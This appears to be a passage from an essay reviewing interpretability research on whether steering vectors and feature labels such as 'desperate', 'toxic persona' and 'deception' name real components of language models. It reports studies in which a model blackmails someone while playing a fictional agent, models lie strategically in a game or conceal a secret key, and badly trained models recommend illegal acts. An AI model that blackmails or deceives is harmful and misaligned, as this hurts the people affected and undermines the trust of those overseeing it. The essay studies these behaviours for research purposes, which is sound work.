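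The effect on blackmail was partly selective. Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate, so neither a push of this size nor a negative mood is enough to cause blackmail. But suppressing "nervous" raised it, and the model then wrote with few moral reservations. Blackmail was most common with a little added anger and became rarer with more, apparently because an enraged Alex told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten with. The researchers describe the emotion vectors as one of many factors in blackmail, and they don't claim that emotions have stronger representations than other concepts.

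The results also don't show how many emotions the model distinguishes, because the number of vectors, 171, is just the length of a word list. The team sorted the vectors into ten groups that made sense, with joy and excitement in one and sadness and grief in another. Two dimensions, roughly how pleasant and how intense an emotion is, accounted for 41 per cent of the variation among the vectors. The "calm" vector makes the model less likely to write the word "desperate", so calm and desperation may be largely opposite ends of one unit.

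"Desperate" may not be the right name either. The vector makes the model more likely to write "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as words such as "desperate". During ordinary programming work, it became active when Claude noted how much of its token budget it had used and wrote that it needed to be efficient. That sounds more like urgency than despair. In one of the steered transcripts, Alex also believes that it has only minutes left. If the vector stood for urgency, the blackmail results could look the same. Someone could test which name fits better by measuring the vector in stories about people who have lost all hope but are in no hurry.

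### Why a successful push doesn't settle the name

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to explain the general problem. If activity in some layer predicts when a model will refuse a request, researchers can read refusal from that layer. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, they know that this intervention works on the prompts they tried. They still haven't shown that they have found the model's own mechanism for refusing. The data can also limit what researchers can learn. If mood and topic always change together in the examples, researchers can't tell from them which of the two a direction represents.

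*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for caution. To a first approximation, adding v changes the output by Jv, where J is a table of numbers giving how strongly each output responds to each part of the internal activity. Let w be a vector that has no effect on the output, so that Jw = 0. Then

J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

and the vectors v and v + w steer the model equally well, although they point in different directions. For example, suppose a model's politeness depends only on the first of two internal numbers. Adding (3, 0) or (3, 5) will make it equally polite, and its answers can't tell the researcher which of them is "the politeness vector".

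A direction can even have the opposite effect to the one its label suggests. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied three models and five concepts, including corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. They found directions that reliably distinguished texts showing a concept from texts that didn't, but adding these directions made the model show less of the concept. Similarly, sprinklers run when there is a fire, but turning them on reduces it. The researchers developed a way to detect and reverse these directions, which improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

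Finally, a large push can itself cause side effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that steering can produce activity unlike any that later layers received in training, and can change other features that overlap with the intended one. When Anthropic subtracted a persona vector from a model that had acquired a bad trait in training, the trait faded, but the model also became less capable in general.

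Steering is still useful. Torop and his co-authors discovered the reversed directions only because they steered with them, and reading the labels would not have revealed the problem. Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour, but it may not show which concept the direction represents, because several concepts may predict the same effect.

### Splitting misalignment into personas

Wang and colleagues also compared the effects of different persona features. Strengthening "toxic persona" led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while strengthening "sarcasm/satire" could produce factual errors. These results gave the researchers a reason to divide the single misalignment score they had begun with, whereas Gall's followers never found a comparable reason to divide the faculty of benevolence.

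Adjusting the features could also increase or reduce misbehaviour. Suppressing "toxic persona" reduced it in the badly trained models. In the four models that Vetter and colleagues studied, strengthening a single feature made well-behaved versions misbehave in up to 62 per cent of answers, and steering reduced misbehaviour in misaligned versions to nearly normal rates.

But each badly trained model had its own mixture of faults, and no single feature produced the same mixture as any of them. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features lead to behaviour. They also call their case relatively easy, because they knew about the misbehaviour in advance, could measure it easily, and were comparing a model before and after a short period of training.

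It is also unclear whether "persona" is the right word. Sarcasm is a style of writing as much as a type of character, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that earlier work had found persona and style entangled. The paper includes a test meant to separate them and treats a comparison with random directions as essential. *Persona vectors*, Anthropic's summary of its own research, leaves open whether there is a natural "persona basis", a set of basic traits from which a model builds all the others. Without one, "evil" and "sycophancy" might be useful directions that don't correspond to components.

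### Why deception is a harder case

"Deception" describes a relation between several things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* gives the standard philosophical definition, which is intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. A model that deceives in this sense needs some record of what is true, some idea of what the listener thinks, and a goal that the false belief would serve. An honest model also needs the first two, for example to correct a user's mistake. Deception may therefore be like benevolence, produced jointly by parts that also have other functions.

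Experiments so far give this suspicion some support. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), the model Llama 3.3 70B played a game in which it lied about its faction. The researchers searched for features whose automatic labels mentioned deception, including one called "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and turned them fully down and fully up, but the model kept lying. The researchers suggest that the labels may be inaccurate or the features may not capture the mechanism behind strategic lying. The labels could also accurately describe text about deception, which a model can process without deceiving anyone.

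Other research depends on such labels. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) steered features related to deception and roleplay in the same model to test whether its claims to be conscious were sincere or an act. This test works only if the features do what their labels suggest, so the researchers applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer general questions truthfully. This is a sensible check because a feature that governed honesty should affect more than one topic.

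Another way to avoid bad labels is to choose features by their effects. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) does this with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but approximate a layer's output from its input. The model had a secret key. If it revealed the key, the researchers raised a feature to six times its original strength, and if it didn't, they set the feature to minus four times that strength. They kept the features that reversed the outcome, 112 in all, as "deception features".

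The definition of deception is weak because the researchers counted every answer that didn't reveal the key as deceptive, but a model that openly declines to share a secret isn't deceiving anyone. The list could therefore include features for refusing requests, or features that disrupted the answer. The researchers compared the ten most common features with 100 random groups of ten others. This comparison can show that the ten are unusual, but not that they are related to deception.

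If deception were a single feature and a dictionary had found it, lies should be easier to detect with the dictionary than without it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports a test on Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, with several types of lie. Probes on sparse features generally did no better than probes on the raw activity, and often did slightly worse. The main exception was a setting where signs of deception overlapped with signals related to safety. The test covered only one layer, so the autoencoder may have missed the right feature.

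The word "deception" can also imply that the concealment is wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes three mechanisms that a researcher might find in a model. One hides from regulators that the model can write malicious software, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain in order to send them to emergency care. A detector might label all three deceptive because they all conceal information, but most people would want to remove only the first. The mechanisms differ partly in who is entitled to the information, which is not a fact about the network.

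### Representing a trait and having it

Gall thought the organ of benevolence made people kind, but a benevolence feature in a neural network might be active only when the text is about kindness. A historian of the slave trade can think about cruelty without being cruel, and a network that couldn't represent cruelty would be bad at recognizing it.

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle of the "desperate" vector is a direction in Claude's activity, and the content is whatever that direction stands for, perhaps desperation. A trait differs from both because it is a disposition of the whole system to behave in certain ways in certain situations. Knowing the vehicle and the content exactly would still leave open how the model uses the representation. For example, a system that represents a house being on fire might believe that the house is on fire,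 or it might intend to set fire to it.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same emotion vectors are active for the user, people in stories and the assistant, depending on whose emotion matters for the next few words, so the vectors are not specific to Claude's own character. We don't need to suppose that Claude was terrified in the Tylenol example, where the user wasn't terrified either.

The researchers nevertheless say that Claude has "functional emotions". By this they mean that it expresses itself and behaves like a person under the influence of an emotion, and that representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. They don't claim that it feels anything. They argue that the difference between representing an emotion and being moved by it is smaller in a language model than in a person. A novelist who imagines a desperate character will write about desperate acts without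 committing any. Claude also writes the words of a character, the assistant, but the assistant's emails can reach real people and its code can run.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think this claims too much. In their view, emotions interpret a situation and reorganize how a person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and it lasts for a while. They accept that Claude does something like the interpreting but see no sign of the reorganizing. They conclude that the Anthropic team found representations of emotion concepts, not emotions.

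They add an argument from neuroscience. A large review of brain imaging found that emotions such as fear and anger don't consistently activate distinct regions, and later work found that the patterns vary between people and between occasions. They therefore see a steady vector for fear as more like knowledge of what "fear" means than like fear. This is a good point. If "fear" doesn't name a single mechanism in people but has a neat direction in a network, the direction may reflect how people write about fear more than fear itself.

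Goldenberg and Gross are less convincing when they say that Claude's processing can't reorganize itself because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. The structure is fixed, but a language model's activity determines which earlier words it draws on, so an emotion vector could change which ones it uses. The Anthropic team say they mostly measured what the model wrote, so we don't yet know whether steering it towards fear narrows what it takes into account. Researchers could test this.

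Persona features suggest where to look for a trait in a network. Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o learned its misaligned personas from its original training text. Later training on bad advice made the "toxic persona" feature more active when the model answered ordinary questions. On this account, having the feature is almost no evidence of a model's character, since any model that can write a convincing villain may have one. The nearest thing to a trait is whatever activates the feature while the model is speaking as the assistant. Gall judged character by the size of an organ, but to judge whether a model is malicious, a researcher has to find out when the model uses its representation of malice.

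### Whether the name explains anything

If a researcher says that Alex resorted to blackmail because its "desperate" vector was active, that explanation is better than Gall's, because the researcher can measure the vector before the blackmail happens and can change it. Some of these vectors also predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet, which a new word for the behaviour could not do. The "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. Anthropic used its vectors to predict which training examples would make a model more sycophantic, and the predicted examples included requests for romantic roleplay.

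The explanation still leaves out how an active vector leads to a threatening email. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) calls words that hide such gaps in a mechanistic account "filler terms". "Desperate" is a filler term if researchers use it without going on to explain that step.

Goedecke defends everyday words on more modest grounds. He thinks that GPT-4o really was more obsequious than o3, another OpenAI model, even though nobody knows which patterns in a network or a brain correspond to "obsequious". This seems right, and it doesn't conflict with the criticism of feature labels, because people can call a model's behaviour obsequious, and predict more of it, without assuming that the model has a component for obsequiousness. They start to risk repeating Gall's error when they use the word to label a direction in the network.

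He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) show how a word such as "deception" can lead to further analysis, using three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr. They propose that researchers ask first what deceptive behaviour achieves and what would count as success, then which steps could produce the behaviour, and then which parts of the network carry out those steps. Researchers would have to find out, for instance, how the model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and how the two combine. Most researchers have concentrated on the parts, and He and colleagues think they have paid too little attention to what the behaviour is for.

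Research on truth has made some progress of this kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes early probes that seemed to detect from a model's activity whether a statement was true, which led one team to conclude that a model knows when it is lying. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that these probes often relied on things that merely accompanied truth in the training examples. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built better sets of statements and found a new direction in the models' activity. When they changed the activity along this direction, the models treated false statements as true, or true ones as false. The direction is plausibly a component of lying, though an honest model would need it too.

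## Describing networks without starting from everyday mental terms

Marks and Tegmark had better evidence than earlier teams, but they still began with the word "true" and looked for something in the network to match it. Anyone who works in this order will miss operations that have no everyday name. Researchers could instead use evidence from the network to revise their vocabulary by dropping, splitting or adding terms. Gall never used evidence from the brain to revise his list in this way.

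### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and language models divide up the world differently, so researchers need new words (neologisms) for concepts that only one side has. One of their reasons is that familiar words can bias researchers. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single neuron whose activity matched the sentiment of reviews fairly well, and they named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

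Spurzheim also invented words, but "philoprogenitiveness" still meant the love of offspring. Here, the model learns to respond to the new word. The researchers give the word a list of numbers like the one the model has for every token, put the word into prompts, and adjust the numbers until the model gives the kind of answer they want. Only those numbers change, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

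In one experiment, researchers asked Gemma, an open Google model, to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69 per cent chance of hitting the right number within ten tries. Gemma guessed 5 and 7 far more often than other numbers, and its chance was only about 20 per cent even after a hundred tries. A new word that the researchers had trained to produce varied answers made its guesses much more diverse.

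The researchers used that word to teach the model a human concept. To learn a concept from the model, they had Gemma score its own answers and trained a new word on the contrast between the best and the worst. Asking for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense produced an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The difference is small, but Gemma's response to a request for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe was informative. It refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, which nobody could have learned from the English word "good".

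*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, trained new words for seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, with 2,100 examples for each. On average, using the new word closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the behaviour in the examples, but the word for long answers closed only 36 per cent.

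The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant. Its synonyms for the single-sentence word included "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. A person checking labels for plausibility would probably have rejected "lack". But many of the synonyms had little effect, and the first one on each list closed only 25 per cent of the gap on average.

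As with persona vectors, the success of one of these words doesn't show that the network already had a unit for the concept. People also still decide what most of the words mean, because they choose the concepts and have another model write the examples. The most interesting exception is a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, a property with no everyday name. Gemma's answers had this property 67 per cent of the time when the prompt used the new word, and 28 per cent of the time when it contained five examples instead.

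### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

A system that outperforms people may use concepts that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. AlphaZero looks ahead through many possible sequences of moves and chooses one. The researchers assumed that it often prefers a sequence because of some concept, and that the concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activity. They searched for directions that satisfied

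v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activity at step t of the chosen sequence, z⁻ₜ is the activity at the same step of a worse one, and the dot product measures how far the activity extends along v. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. The search favors directions with few non-zero entries and uses no names for chess strategies.

Most of the concepts were useless, so the researchers filtered them. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 per cent of the time in positions illustrating the concept. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than human games did.

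They then tested 13 concepts on four leading grandmasters. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. At first the players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles. They then studied its calculations for the same puzzles, without any names for the concepts, and found its move in 24 of 51 new ones. All four players improved. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

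This is good evidence that the players learned something, but they may not have learned the particular concepts. As the researchers acknowledge, the puzzles may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The earlier version of AlphaZero improved less when it trained on random positions than when it trained on examples of a concept, but the study made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

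In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated to that square. This made it worthwhile, in one continuation, to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero planned to push a pawn that was protecting its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the two plans have in common. They wrote the verbal description of the concept themselves and say that it may not capture everything. Still, the grandmaster's score on this concept rose from none out of four to two out of four.

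The researchers also required a concept to be a single direction and to be teachable, so they could not find concepts without those properties. Chess helped them because they could check every answer against the move of a much stronger player, but there is no comparable standard for tact. Even if someone can learn a concept from a network, that concept may not be a separate component of it.

### Dividing the parameters before naming anything

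A network's parameters are the fixed numbers that determine how each layer changes the activity it receives. Sparse autoencoders divide the activity, which is the result of the computation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed dividing the parameters instead and defined a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour on each input.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version of this method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Most of the parameters that do the computing are in tables called weight matrices. The researchers wrote each matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

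W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece, or subcomponent, measures how far the incoming activity extends in the direction v and adds a corresponding amount of the direction u to the output. Training favoured divisions in which the model needed few subcomponents for any given input. Training also required that switching off the others, fully or partly and in any combination, have little effect on the output. A search procedure kept looking for the combinations that disrupted the output most.

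Without the second requirement, someone could invent a separate component for every sentence in the training text and use only that component for that sentence. The output would be perfect, but the components would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. The requirement rules this out because leaving on a component invented for one sentence would spoil the output for others.

The method had 38,912 subcomponents available and used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 for each token. When the researchers repeated the training with between half and four times as many available, the number in use, by a stricter count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, however, used more features whenever they had more available. So this method seems to avoid the splitting that makes the number of features depend on the size of the dictionary.

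In the last step, a language model wrote a label of about eight words for each subcomponent, based on up to 30 examples of its activity. Some labels were wrong. For example, two subcomponents were active mainly just after the first token of a text, but their labels did not reflect this.

The division also crossed the boundaries between parts that engineers had built. Language models contain attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens, and researchers often describe a particular head as the one that attends to the previous token. In this model, a pair of subcomponents produced much of that attention in several heads at once. Removing their joint contribution destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. A researcher who treated each head as a unit would have split one operation into several.

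The division is still incomplete. With only the necessary subcomponents switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents whose removal ruined the output. The clearest labels so far are for things like brackets, emoticons and forms of the verb "to be", rather than traits like honesty.

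Researchers must judge what counts as a simple component and how much weight to give simplicity against accuracy. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled general measure of simplicity. They also note that one must first accept the philosophical premise that a real network has such mechanisms.

### Testing a description by swapping internal states

Researchers can test a description with an interchange intervention, however they arrived at it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains the procedure. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records part of its internal state. She then runs it on another input, the base, and replaces the same part of the internal state with what she recorded. If her description is right, she can predict the output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores a description by the share of swaps for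 which the prediction is correct.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind these tests. It treats both the network and the description as causal models, one more detailed than the other. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied such tests to Alpaca, a large language model. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits that work with making the tests practical beyond small, controlled settings.

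Two descriptions of a network can both fit its behavior even if neither matches how it computes. Suppose a network stores three numbers, a, b and c, in three separate places and adds them all in one step. It could be described as first working out a + b and then adding c, or as first working out b + c and then adding a.

Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (10, 20, 40). To test the first description, the researcher treats the first two places together as the store for a + b, and replaces their contents with those from the source:

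- network's output: 10 + 20 + 3 = 33
- first description's prediction: 30 + 3 = 33

To test the second description, she does the same with the last two places:

- network's output: 1 + 20 + 40 = 61
- second description's prediction: 1 + 60 = 61

Both descriptions pass, and they would pass for any other numbers, although the network never works out either partial sum.

A description can still fail the test. Suppose another network stores a + b in one place and c in another. The first description passes again. The second fails because it still predicts 61, while swapping the first place gives 33, swapping the second place gives 43, and swapping both gives 70.

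The researcher could also find that the first network stores no partial sums. The inputs (1, 4, 3) and (2, 3, 3) have the same a + b, so a place that stored only this sum would contain the same value for both, but in the first network the contents differ. The usual score would not show this because it measures only whether the outputs match.

Researchers have to choose which part of the network corresponds to each term in the description, and *Interpretability at Scale* counts a description as faithful only relative to that choice. They also have to choose which swaps to test, since the theory does not specify them, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. They often re-encode the activity before swapping, because a quantity may be spread over many neurons. A very flexible re-encoding could itself perform the computation credited to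 the network, like Goedecke's mind-reader who already knew German. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) asks in its subtitle whether causal abstraction is enough to interpret networks.

Swapping could nevertheless make claims about deception much more precise. Suppose a model lies in one run by saying that a spider has six legs, and correctly names the capital of France in another. A researcher thinks she has found the part of its state that represents an intention to deceive. If she is right, moving that state from the first run to the second should make the model name the wrong capital, such as Lyon. If the model answers "six" instead, she has probably moved the content of one lie. A test that only counted false answers would not distinguish between these two results.

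### Is there one correct division?

Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of this research as carving networks at their joints. The image comes from Plato, who compared good classification to cutting up an animal where its parts naturally meet. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams and colleagues judge a division by how well it serves the researchers' purpose, and deny that only one division can be correct.

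The network that adds three numbers in one step shows where the two views differ. Someone who only wants to predict what happens when two of the numbers change can use either description, but anyone who wants to know what the network works out along the way should reject both. Williams and colleagues still don't have to accept every description, because the second one makes false predictions about the other network regardless of anyone's purpose.

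If networks have natural parts, methods with different assumptions should tend to find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues found a steady number of subcomponents, but this is only weak evidence that the parts are the same, because two divisions can have the same number of parts with different boundaries. They also report that the subcomponents' output directions had low similarity between versions of different sizes.

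The interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), doubts that even a full catalogue of features could describe a network completely. An older example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows what a catalogue could miss. A programmer complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The program contained no such rule, and the habit came from the way its rules worked together. Similarly, a language model could be evasive without any part that represents evasion.

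Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim have a related doubt about exhaustive maps. They think a useful description has to leave out most of the detail. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but this has not been enough to understand how it works.

Another objection to giving up everyday words is practical: people want to know whether a model is honest and what it intends. If a hospital asks whether a model would conceal a dosing mistake, a list of 205 active subcomponents doesn't answer the question until someone translates it into everyday words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that existing words could probably describe any new concept, though only at great length. A translator can also explain where two concepts differ. If a model's concept of a good answer matched ours except that it favoured long ones, people could ask for answers that were good in the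 model's sense but short.

This objection is correct, but the hospital needs the everyday word only to ask its question. Researchers could give the model records that contain a dosing mistake, see when it fails to report the mistake, and look for the components that cause the omission. They might find that the same components also make it leave trivial details out of every summary. They could then tell the hospital which mistakes the model is likely to omit, without having found a component for dishonesty.
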